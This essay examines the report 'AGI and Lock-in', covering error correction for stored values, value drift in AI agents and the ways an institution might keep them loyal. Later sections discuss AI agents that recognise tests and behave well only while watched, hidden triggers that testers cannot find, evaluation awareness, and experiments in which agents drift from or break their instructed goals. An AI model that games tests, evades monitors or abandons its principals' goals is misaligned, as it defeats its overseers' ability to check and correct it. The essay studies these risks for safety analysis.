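# Competition, value drift and copying errors as objections to "AGI and Lock-in"

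## What the report claims and what it assumes

In writing about humanity's long-term future, lock-in is an event after which far fewer outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. Human extinction is the clearest example. Another would be a world government that kept one set of values in force for millions of years. Several writers on advanced artificial intelligence have asked whether AI could make such a government possible. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), thought it could, but he listed the idea among the weakest parts of his series of essays on AI, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it.

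Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden, the lead author, did most of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Riedel, a physicist, had started an unfinished version at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Shulman contributed many of the ideas. The report dates from October 2022, although the website that now hosts it shows a release date a year later.

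"AGI and Lock-in" argues that the long-run future is undetermined now but could become determined fairly soon, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people stabilise society in many different forms, and early events would decide which. Finnveden and colleagues contrast this with two other views. The first is that the outcome is more or less fixed already, whether because humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, because Darwinian pressure will drive intelligent life towards maximal reproduction wherever it spreads, or because moral reflection will reliably lead it to some higher goal. The second is that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years. They think such permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but allow that someone could reasonably argue that any one of the other outcomes is probable.

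"AGI and Lock-in" defines AGI as AI advanced enough that someone could build a system that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It leaves superintelligence aside because human-level minds are easier to reason about and the argument doesn't seem to need anything stronger. It doesn't claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since developing AI with the right stabilising traits could take longer.

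### What counts as lock-in

"AGI and Lock-in" defines lock-in by what an observer could predict. Before a lock-in event, the observer is notably uncertain about how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Afterwards, only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. This imaginary observer is extremely well informed, having watched millions of civilisations like ours, but still has to treat the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as chance.

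In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used "lock-in" to mean a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that definition because it requires saying who has the ability to change things, which gets awkward when the powerful agents are AI systems whose makers designed them not to want the change. They admit that their own definition puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions in the same category as a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it will probably not change its mind.

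"AGI and Lock-in" is most concerned with global value lock-in. Before such a lock-in, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values; afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The lock-in need not be permanent. One that ended after a billion years because of alien contact would still count, provided it had substantially affected the value of the long-run future.

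### Storage, loyalty and defence

"AGI and Lock-in" makes three claims about a world with AGI, and one of its examples, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, can illustrate all three.

"AGI and Lock-in" claims that people could preserve a highly nuanced specification of values far into the future without losing any information. A treaty would record a weapons ban in some thousands of words and leave later readers to guess what its drafters would have thought of weapons that did not yet exist. The paper makes this point about the Bible, whose writers left too little detail for anyone to work out their views on new technologies. With AGI, an institution could instead store a mind, which might be an AI system that had spent a long time going through edge cases with the founders, or a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a founder's brain). Officials in the distant future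 could then ask it about such weapons. Digital error correction, which uses redundancy to detect and undo random errors, would protect the stored mind.

"AGI and Lock-in" also asserts that, with enough investment, AGI-based institutions could with high probability pursue such values competently and faithfully until something external stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop. This would require aligned systems, meaning systems that are good at pursuing the intended goal and that fail only by accident, never by trying to undermine the institution. The systems would not have to be perfect. AI inspectors enforcing the weapons ban could judge some borderline cases differently from the founders, so long as they stopped every egregious breach. But the systems would have to stay loyal while they learned about a changing world, and the paper proposes resets, testing and supervision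 to keep them loyal.

The remaining claim, about defence, is that if most of the world's economic and military powers jointly founded such an institution and armed it against outside threats, it could keep to its purpose for at least millions of years, and possibly for trillions. "AGI and Lock-in" calls an institution dominant if it has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of stably aligned agents, and tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible. The paper assumes dominance and examines whether the institution could keep it, with much less on how anyone would gain it.

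### Why earlier regimes fell

No state has lasted for anything close to a million years, but "AGI and Lock-in" argues that this is weak evidence about a world with AGI, because past states fell for reasons that may not apply in future. It doesn't claim to list every reason. The main ones it gives are close to those in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which says that war, resistance and failed succession plans typically brought totalitarian states down.

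Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also destabilize a state without invading it. Isolated Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after a US fleet appeared in 1853. A world government would face no foreign powers, at least on Earth. But AGI does not unite the world by itself, so removing the threat of foreign intervention is partly a political problem. Finnveden and colleagues need only claim that a large enough part of the world could set up a world government if it wanted to. They add that one has been technologically feasible for so short a time that its absence so far is weak evidence that one can't form.

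Ageing and death, by contrast, do have a technical remedy. When a leader dies, the successor may see things differently, and in democracies opinion keeps shifting as one generation replaces the next. Medical progress, perhaps sped up by AGI, might end ageing in humans. AI systems would not age, and if an institution kept copies of them in many places, no accident or assassin could destroy them all.

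The report cites two people who disagree about how much that would change. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In highlights from his chapter on totalitarianism, posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union greatly reduced its internal killing after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao. He also argues that a totalitarian state needs successors who remain committed to its ideology, but as long as freer countries exist, it must either expose them to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma, which is why Caplan regards movement towards one as the great political danger.

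Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, thinks ageing does far less to limit how long dictators rule. He described his analysis in a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). Using databases of political leaders, he modelled how age affects a ruler's chance of losing power, and estimated that authoritarian leaders who did not age would rule for four more years on average, on top of roughly 12. Sandberg says few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by ambitious people around them. Caplan, by contrast, had put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%.

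The two views conflict less than they seem to. Sandberg's figure is an average, and if one ruler in a hundred gained 400 years, it would rise by four years. For lock-in, the rare long-lived regime matters more than the typical one. But if Sandberg is right about why dictators fall, ending ageing would do little to keep most of them in power, and the case for stability has to depend on reducing the threat from insiders.

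That is the business of the authors' remaining cause, internal rebellion, which they divide in two. Sometimes a regime's essential supporters, such as the army or the security forces, launch a coup or decline to stop one. An institution that gave their jobs to aligned AGI systems would have no such supporters left to defect. In other cases a rebellion could succeed even though those supporters consistently opposed it, and here the authors rely on a sufficiently large gap in power between the regime and its population. They note that an institution could rule out revolution and still let people change its policies by voting. (They discuss new technologies that favour new values as well, but that is really a question about competition.)

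### Feasible is not the same as likely

Everything so far concerns what people could do if they tried. The report spends a few pages on whether they will try, and readers pressed Finnveden and colleagues on the difference when they posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter, Michael Plant, saw a tension between worrying about lock-in, which requires aligned AI, and the common fear that alignment will fail. Finnveden answered that even the pessimists tend to agree alignment is possible given enough time, but doubt whether anyone will manage it before it is too late. If nobody does, the authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so failing to align AI would probably not bring back politics as we know it.

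Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned whether feasibility was the right thing to ask about, arguing that if the only feasible method of lock-in threw away 99% of the potential value of the universe, that loss would matter more than the feasibility. Wei Dai then softened the criticism, allowing that the feasibility of lock-in with such extreme losses might be less obvious to other people. Obvious cases aside, the criticism seems right to me, because we learn little about what will happen from the feasibility of a method whose losses nobody would accept.

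"AGI and Lock-in" gives reasons to think some people would want stability. The pharaoh Akhenaten, for example, tried to stamp out the worship of every god but Aten and gave his monuments names that meant they would stand forever, though traditional religion returned after his death. Groups with little else in common might agree that certain catastrophes must never happen. A post-AGI economy could be rich enough to make stability cheap, in which case disagreement between actors would be a larger obstacle than expense. Stability could also be achieved in stages. An institution could secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries while it decides on its values.

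The most general argument in "AGI and Lock-in" does not depend on motives. If society has a fixed chance *p* of entering a stable state each year, the probability that it has done so within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.1% a year, that probability is about 10% after a century, 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000.

The argument works only if society rarely leaves such states. If society left them at 0.1% a year, the same rate at which it enters them, it would spend only half its time in them over the long run. If it left at 1% a year, it would spend about one year in eleven in them. Karnofsky had relied on the same asymmetry, because societies that reject lock-in keep getting new chances to adopt it, whereas a few years under a society that favours it could settle the matter indefinitely. The yearly chance of entering such a state must also not dwindle to nothing. "AGI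 and Lock-in" replies that if such states became permanently very unlikely, something about the world would already be stable. That is fair, but the argument then makes it probable only that *some* feature of society ends up stable, and doesn't establish which. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism, a much narrower outcome, below 1%, using a calculation it calls highly simplified.

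The claim about defence is also demanding. For an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its yearly risk of collapse below about 0.7 in a million. The report cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk to humanity of around 1 in 10,000 this century. That is about one in a million a year, which would be too high if it stayed constant. The claim therefore needs an AI civilisation to be hardier than ours, and the report argues that it would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes become global catastrophes mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years, killing plants and the animals that eat them. Machines running on nuclear power or stored energy could wait that out, and biological pandemics would not affect them.

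### How sure the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues write that the arguments about storage and defence "seem solid". They are less certain about loyalty. They see many reasons why AI systems could have more stable values than humans and know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift.

"AGI and Lock-in" makes its most confident claim about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long by stagnating completely, giving up growth and new technology and with them most of the need to learn. Lasting billions of years would require leaving Earth, and would bring a greater risk of unforeseeable physical events and of meeting aliens, which the paper describes as the most likely thing to upset a lock-in. Alien contact aside, it says a trillion-year stable society is more likely than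 not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% probability that one is feasible. These estimates are about whether such a society could exist, not whether anyone will build one.

Copying errors, value drift and competition each threaten a different part of this case. According to the objection from copying errors, some storage error will get through over a long enough time, however much redundancy an institution uses. Value drift threatens loyalty, since a perfect record of the founders' wishes is of little use once the agents acting on it want something else. Competition threatens defence, and above all the starting condition of dominance, which rivals might prevent any institution from achieving. Karnofsky had already identified competition between societies as the source of instability that technology seems least likely to remove.

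## Can values be copied without error for a billion years?

No copying process is perfect. Scribes skip lines, cells miscopy DNA, and radiation flips bits in computer memory. Each mistake may be rare, but later copies inherit it, so mistakes accumulate over millions of years. If an institution keeps its founders' values in a file, it will eventually serve a corrupted version of them, even if it follows the file faithfully.

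A commenter on the forum pressed Finnveden on this point. No amount of redundancy can protect a file forever, so what matters is how long it is likely to last and what resources it would take to make it last longer.

### How error correction works

The reply begins with the fact that digital data is discrete, meaning that each stored bit can only be 0 or 1. If a memory cell holding a 1 has lost a little of its charge, the hardware still reads a 1 and writes back a full 1. Small disturbances therefore don't add up as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy, where each copy reproduces the last one's smudges.

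Redundancy protects data against disturbances large enough to flip a bit. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each bit and regularly resets all three to the majority value. If one copy flips, the next reset corrects it, and the bit is lost only if two copies flip between resets. The chance of losing the bit falls exponentially with the number of copies.

Plain repetition wastes storage. The noisy channel theorem from information theory implies that, for long enough messages, a small, fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error arbitrarily low. The theorem doesn't say how to construct such a code, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern codes come close to its limit.

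A stored mind also has to run, and errors could build up over a long computation. The simplest remedy is to split the computation into steps, run each step on several machines, and pass on the most common output. If *r* machines run each step, the chance that the most common output is wrong shrinks roughly as e^(−*cr*), where *c* depends on how reliable the machines are. A computation of *w* steps then has about *w*·e^(−*cr*) such errors. To hold that number constant, *r* must grow in proportion to log *w*, so the total computation grows as *w* log *w* instead of *w*. Going from a trillion steps to a trillion trillion therefore only about doubles the hardware needed per step. Finnveden and colleagues take the *w* log *w* result from John von Neumann's work in the 1950s and a 1990 review by Nicholas Pippenger.

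These methods require discrete numbers, which almost all AI systems already use. A digital machine can also simulate an analogue one to any desired precision.

### A petabyte for a billion years

The commenter asked how much longer a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would have to be to keep the chance of any error over a billion years below 1%. Finnveden started from a failure rate of 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ per byte per month for ordinary computer memory, or about *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. This rate is probably pessimistic, because ordinary memory isn't designed for long-term stability. In Finnveden's scheme, the computer stores *N* copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

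A group fails if more than half its copies flip on the same day. With *k* = (*N* + 1)/2, the daily chance of that is about

C(*N*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *N*. Multiplying by the 3.65 × 10¹¹ days in a billion years gives the expected number of failures per bit, and multiplying again by 8 × 10¹⁵ gives the number for the whole petabyte.

| Copies of each bit | Daily chance of failure | Failures per bit in a billion years | Failures in the petabyte |
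|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.5 | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 3*p*² = 6.8 × 10⁻²² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 2 million |
| 5 | 10*p*³ = 3.4 × 10⁻³² | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |

A single copy of a bit has an e^(−5.5), or 0.4%, chance of never flipping, so an unprotected file would end up as noise. With three copies, each bit has about a one in four billion chance of being wrong, which would still leave around two million wrong bits in a petabyte. (Finnveden wrote "a million", which is the right order of magnitude.) With five copies, the whole petabyte survives with probability e^(−0.0001), or about 99.99%.

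That corrects stray bit flips, but it doesn't protect against earthquakes or someone deleting the wrong file. Finnveden therefore added backups at five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day and each restored within a day. The probability that all five fail together is (0.001)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵ a day, so the chance that this never happens in a billion years is e^(−0.000365), or about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

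The arithmetic is correct, and a much longer period would change the answer little. The commenter pointed out that a billion years may be only a small part of the future. For a trillion years, storing seven copies of each bit at each of six sites would work about as well, so lasting a thousand times longer raises the total storage only from 25 to 42 times the file's size. Better codes would need less. By the noisy channel theorem, the minimum extra storage needed to repair one day's bit flips at this error rate is less than a billionth of the file's size, though a practical code would need more.

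### When copies fail together

The calculation multiplies small probabilities together, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose that one flip in a million comes from a fault that hits every copy of a bit at once, such as a bug in the software that does the daily reset. The petabyte would then collect about 44 billion wrong bits over a billion years. Keeping five thousand copies instead of five would not help, because every copy would hold the same wrong value and the vote would return it.

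The figure for the five sites seems even harder to defend. A chance of 10⁻¹⁵ a day means losing all five together about once in 2.7 trillion years, but a war or a faulty update sent to every site at once could destroy all five real sites.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware errors. If a meteor hits a computer, no way of encoding its data will help. They answer that events this destructive are rare and usually noticeable, so the institution can rebuild the lost site from the others. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action would destroy every copy, and they treat both as problems of defence. The 99.96% chance of survival therefore assumes that nothing hits all the sites at once. Finnveden also thought that a careful design could make errors in the voting itself negligible, but wasn't sure whether this would take somewhat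 more than five copies.

The calculation also assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces hardware as it fails. Error correction can't recover data from a hard drive that has lost its magnetism, and Finnveden did not know how hard it would be to build storage that could last a billion years untouched. Finnveden replied that anyone attempting lock-in would want a working civilisation anyway, and could run its essential parts on protected hardware too. That is reasonable, but it means the file and the institution depend on each other, and a long enough lapse in maintenance would destroy the file.

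### Who would pay for 25 copies

The same commenter wondered whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit a civilisation ever produced would be a serious handicap. But the handicap would be small if it needed this protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. For instance, if those files made up a millionth of everything it stored, keeping 25 copies of each would increase its storage by 0.0024%.

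Finnveden also questioned whether carelessness about errors would be an advantage. Cancer tends to reduce an organism's fitness, and random errors might likewise split a future civilisation into squabbling factions that a unified enemy could easily conquer. In that case, even a civilisation with no interest in preserving its values would want to prevent such errors. This argument is speculative, and it covers only errors that do damage, while some changes to the founders' values might not weaken a civilisation in war.

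The commenter also worried that an institution with no rivals might accept some risk of drift in exchange for, say, ten times as much effective storage. Finnveden answered that such an institution would be very rich in any case. If more resources were of little further use to its values, it could easily give up the extra storage to protect against drift. If it always valued having more, it would notice that most resources lie in space, far in the future, and would care a great deal about who controlled them. Finnveden allowed an exception for values that discount the future or are indifferent to the most likely kinds of drift. A simpler answer is that dropping the protection can't free up much storage if only a few files have it.

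### Evolution without mutations

Diseases evolve because occasional mistakes in copying DNA or RNA produce variants for natural selection to act on. Nearly perfect copying would remove this source of variation. Finnveden and colleagues think something like a computer virus could probably arise without anyone designing it, but that an institution could make this very unlikely by using error correction to reduce copying mistakes to "effectively 0". A program that spread anyway would be unchanged after a million copies, which should make it easier to find and remove.

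Work on artificial replicators fits this argument. Von Neumann designed a theoretical machine that builds copies of itself on a grid of simple cells. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of such systems, he held that a true self-reproducer must be able to pass on mutations, but his own example had no source of variation and so no Darwinian evolution. In the experiments of *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), one kind of program replicates with an instruction that copies all 32 of its bytes verbatim. The mutations come from a separate operation that the experimenters added, which overwrites a randomly chosen byte with a random value.

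Variation can also arise without copying errors, because AI systems that start from the same file will differ once they have worked in different places and received different inputs. Finnveden and colleagues expect this variation to be fairly small, and would use resets and supervision to limit it. It could still matter if the institution routinely copied its most successful agents along with everything they had learned, because selection could then act on inherited differences even if every copy was exact.

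### Copying across space

Settling other stars requires values to be copied many more times and makes supervision harder. An institution could outlive the Earth by settling only a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages between systems take years. If it spread across many galaxies, its distant parts could no longer communicate. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in could survive even then, provided each expedition has stable values. Branches that met again might have developed different procedures, but they could settle the differences using rules that both had preserved perfectly since they separated.

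Shulman had made a similar case in a 2012 blog post about self-replicating probes, machines that travel to a star and build more of themselves there. Comparing redundant copies and using error-correcting codes would make a meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude less likely than in life on Earth. Shulman also guessed that carrying the founders' instructions might add only a billionth to a probe's data and slow it by a trillionth, putting it about a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years.

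*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), an economic model of interstellar settlement, concludes instead that selection comes to determine how settlers at the frontier behave. It assumes "sufficient diversity or mutability of colonist values", and either is enough. Error correction can remove the mutability, but settlers may still set out with different values, so the result doesn't need copying errors. In a mailing-list post from the same year, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson wrote that it was not clear how much mutation such replicators would undergo. Hanson's settlers also make short hops and so go through many generations, whereas the long-range settlement described in *Space races* needs only a few, which leaves less opportunity for errors or selection.

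Kowald (2016) presents the most direct challenge to Shulman's view in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, which tries to explain why nobody has found alien probes in our solar system. Kowald considers manufacturing errors, which occur "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. A slightly inaccurate machine makes slightly worse parts, which the next probe uses to make its own. In a toy model, each generation keeps 95% of the last one's function, and replication stops when function falls to 10%, after about 45 generations. With stars five light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years from home.

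Digital error correction alone can't answer this, because it protects a probe's blueprint but not the tools that build the next probe. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations would prevent mutation. Accurate manufacturing would help with the errors that codes can't correct. Kowald points out that living cells face the same problem with the machinery that makes their proteins, and that above a critical level of accuracy the errors settle at a stable rate instead of growing. A probe that could measure its parts well enough against an intact blueprint might also keep its errors stable.

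Kowald grants that such a probe is possible but argues that nobody would pay for it, because builders who live for a few millennia at most would prefer a cheaper probe that replicates faster and explores only the nearby stars. That may be a good explanation for the missing aliens, but it is a poor objection to lock-in, since an institution of unageing AI systems that wants to last for a billion years would pay for the more expensive probe.

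The journey may be a bigger difficulty. At 1% of the speed of light, Kowald's probe takes 500 years to reach the next star, with no outside supply of replacement parts. Bit flips would be manageable. Even without resets during the trip, seven copies of each bit would almost certainly preserve a petabyte at Finnveden's error rate, though radiation in space would probably raise that rate. But Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) suggests that such probes are really limited by ageing materials and the difficulty of rebuilding a whole industrial supply chain from raw rock. It questions whether any material could survive a transit of 10,000 years or more. If none can, the probe will fail to arrive, which would limit how far an institution could spread but would not corrupt its values.

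A probe that arrives and works but has changed would be worse than one that fails. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, studied what happens if some probes mutate, stop recognising the originals as their own kind, and consume them for materials. In their model, the mutants also use the same raw resources as the originals, so they can survive without them. The originals die out and the mutants spread in their place, even if the mutation happens only once.

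So a single bad copy anywhere in the fleet could be enough. Chen and colleagues assume that errors are unavoidable whatever correction the builders install. This is plausible for manufacturing but only technically true for the blueprint, because a new probe can check its copy against a 256-bit checksum and refuse to start if the check fails. A random corruption would pass about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. Chen and colleagues advise against a "kill" code that disables mutated probes, partly because the code might itself mutate in a way that slows the probes' spread. But their aim is to keep probes of some kind spreading, whereas an institution trying to preserve its values should prefer a disabled probe to one with altered values.

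Even a perfect checksum would guarantee only that the new probe starts with the right file. Finnveden and colleagues concede that error correction ensures that programs are stored and executed correctly, but does not protect against unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI system could change its goals because of something it has learned, without any hardware error.

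## Can AI agents keep the same values while they learn?

An institution that acts in the world needs agents that learn facts about the places where they work and adjust their rules of thumb as conditions change. If an agent's goals aren't separate from the rest of its thinking, some of that learning may change its goals too.

An AI system could easily keep the same values while it learned if its goals were stored separately from its knowledge. Suppose the goals were an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, kept in a file that the system consulted whenever it made a plan. The system could learn anything without changing the file, so the institution would only have to protect the file with error correction. A commenter on the forum suggested that lock-in would be the default for such systems. Finnveden agreed that a clean separation would make most of the discussion of drift irrelevant, but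 had mostly imagined the harder case, without that separation, while writing.

Humans are an example of the harder case. Finnveden and colleagues observe that people seem to hold their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, which can change when people go hungry, grow older, come under social pressure or hear a new argument. Evolution gave humans rough goals that tended to help them reproduce, and it probably favoured some of this flexibility because the most useful goals varied with circumstances. Developers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals could leave out the effects of hunger and age, but the system would still have to learn.

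A goal can also change while its wording stays the same, because most goals refer to other concepts and an agent's concepts shift as it learns. An agent ordered to protect "people" might have formed that concept when every person had exactly one body. If minds could later be copied, the meaning of the order would be unclear. In the extreme case, which researchers call an ontological crisis, an agent replaces its whole picture of the world and finds nothing in the new one that clearly matches the terms of its old goal. Finnveden and colleagues consider shifting concepts especially hard to handle. They think drift might be exceptionally rare, but they can't be confident of that, so they look for ways to keep an institution stable even if its agents sometimes drift.

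### Asking the original judge

Suppose the founders of an institution want it to preserve democracy. They store an AI judge that has spent years discussing with them what "preserving democracy" means. Three centuries later, engineers learn to copy human minds, and a candidate's supporters make a million copies of themselves before an election. The institution must decide whether each copy gets a vote.

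It could start by booting up a fresh copy of the original judge. The past three centuries can't have changed this copy's values, because it didn't live through them. But it has also never heard of mind copying. Before ruling, it must learn how copying works and what elections have become, and that briefing could shift its values or be worded in a way that favours one answer. A restart therefore removes only the drift that comes from information the judge doesn't need.

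The work of most of the institution's agents would be more routine. An agent that checks voter registrations needs little memory from one day to the next, so the institution could return it to a well-tested state every evening. Testers would then have to consider only a day's worth of inputs. Resets also stop drift from accumulating. Without them, an agent with a 0.1% chance of drifting each year has only a 37% chance of keeping its values for 1,000 years. With a reset every year, the chance that it has drifted at any given moment never rises above 0.1%. Some agents would still drift, and the next reset would restore their values unless they had tampered with the stored original, but they might already have done something irreversible.

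Other jobs need a long memory. A researcher studying copied minds might need years of context, so "AGI and Lock-in" proposes that copies who spend much less time on the subject supervise the researcher and approve every new insight or design. These supervisors would only need to recognise a disastrous action, not know the best one. They could also hear a short, accurate summary of the researcher's conclusions. If a less-informed copy were confident that a conclusion broke a rule it never wanted broken, the institution would treat that as a sign of drift. For example, a researcher who had decided that elections were obsolete would struggle to persuade a copy that had just talked with the founders.

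But the researcher might be right. Less-informed supervisors can't always tell drift from a good argument they haven't yet understood, and if they always win these disagreements, the institution blocks both. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could suppress changes that most people would want, such as those that come from moral reflection.

For complex goals such as democracy, "AGI and Lock-in" proposes leaving interpretation to central judges as far as communication allows. Local officials would try to do what the judges wanted and ask when they were unsure, so they wouldn't need their own theories of democracy. Supervisors could then check whether an official predicts the judges' rulings accurately and is motivated to follow them, which is easier than checking its grasp of a complicated ideal. Centralisation creates a single point of failure, so the institution might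 use several judges who settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling.

For the election case, it could run many copies of the judge and brief each one differently. Some might hear about the candidate's scheme first, and others about the lives of the copied people. The judges could also advise on how to brief further judges. If their verdicts depended on the order of the arguments, the judges themselves would recognise that something had gone wrong. A majority vote would deal with random drift. If each of 11 judges had an independent 5% chance of error, the majority would be wrong only about six times in a million.

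The institution would also test its agents' loyalty by placing copies of them in simulated situations, especially high-stakes ones, such as an election official seeing a colleague tamper with the count. A disloyal agent that recognised the test could behave well until it was over. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as competent as the agent would notice any clue it could use, and could design tests that left it unsure whether it was being tested. However, the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment testing suggests several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour in today's AI systems are weakening.

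An agent that suspects it is being tested may not be able to tell tests from real work, since it might be just as suspicious during both. Its suspicion matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong user cheema points out that Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

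Testers can't fake every input an agent might encounter. For example, an agent could plan to misbehave only when it saw the prime factors of a particular enormous number, which it could check easily but testers couldn't find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an agent whenever an unprecedented input appears, or inspecting its internal computations. With good enough tools, inspectors could see whether the agent was trying to tell if it was being tested. They might even edit its beliefs to make it certain that it wasn't. They could also watch for a change in its goals without reading the argument that caused it, so that they weren't persuaded by it too.

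Nobody knows how interpretable AGI will be. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote large resources to the problem could eventually build highly transparent systems, partly because many copies of an AGI could do the analysis. They also think that an institution with all these methods could probably eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They note that resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and perhaps to AI minds, but that unscrupulous founders might not care.

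### Drift in present-day agents

Researchers have started to measure how well language models keep to their goals over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. Each model received a goal, either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions, and then saw emails and news articles that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds. Their drift score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the share of the budget invested in line with the goal fell compared with runs without this pressure.

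When the instructions stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell sharply when the instructions added that profit was the model's only goal. In a harder test, models had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 trading quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It did sometimes fail to sell all its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

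To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. They suspect the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but call the evidence for this only suggestive.

If that is right, resets should help, because they erase the pattern. But an institution could undo the benefit by giving a fresh agent its predecessor's records. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) ran newer models in the same trading simulation, with ten seeds per experiment, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then gave these models the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, and let them continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted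 the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the variants of the experiment.

Some of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. That looks more like poor execution than a change of values. The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, in which models prioritized patients in an emergency room. After inheriting a history of drift under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Even so, the experiments suggest a risk for the institution's judges and supervisors, who might pick up a drifted agent's habits from reading its files.

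Agents can also drift towards the values they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with ten runs per condition. In one condition, the instructions told the agent to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code argued for keeping it. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run. Pressure in the opposite direction had little effect on it.

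An institution might welcome that kind of stubbornness if its agents had learned the founders' values in training. But the stubbornness wasn't universal. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped following instructions to protect privacy when the comments appealed to usefulness.

The models in these experiments received their goals in written instructions and had no further training, so the experiments don't test whether such training would change a model's values. They also used today's systems, not what a rich institution could build given centuries to work on the problem.

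### A flaw that every copy shares

The strongest objection in the forum thread applies even if every agent is loyal. A commenter imagined a civilisation that had locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. The civilisation makes "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is false, but it relies on a reasoning flaw that is widespread in the civilisation, and the new design optimises something other than pleasure.

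Resetting the system wouldn't help, because the original copy has the same flaw and would have to hear the argument to judge it. Briefing many copies in different ways might not help either, if they all fail at the same step. The vote of 11 judges was reliable only because their errors were independent. If 1% of hard cases involved an argument that fooled every copy, the majority would be wrong in at least 1% of hard cases. Adding copies wouldn't lower that rate, just as it wouldn't protect against a hardware fault that strikes every copy at once.

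Loyalty tests would not detect a problem, because all the agents sincerely want more pleasure. A less-informed supervisor might object to a conclusion that sounded alarming in summary, but "twice as much pleasure" sounds like exactly what the founders wanted.

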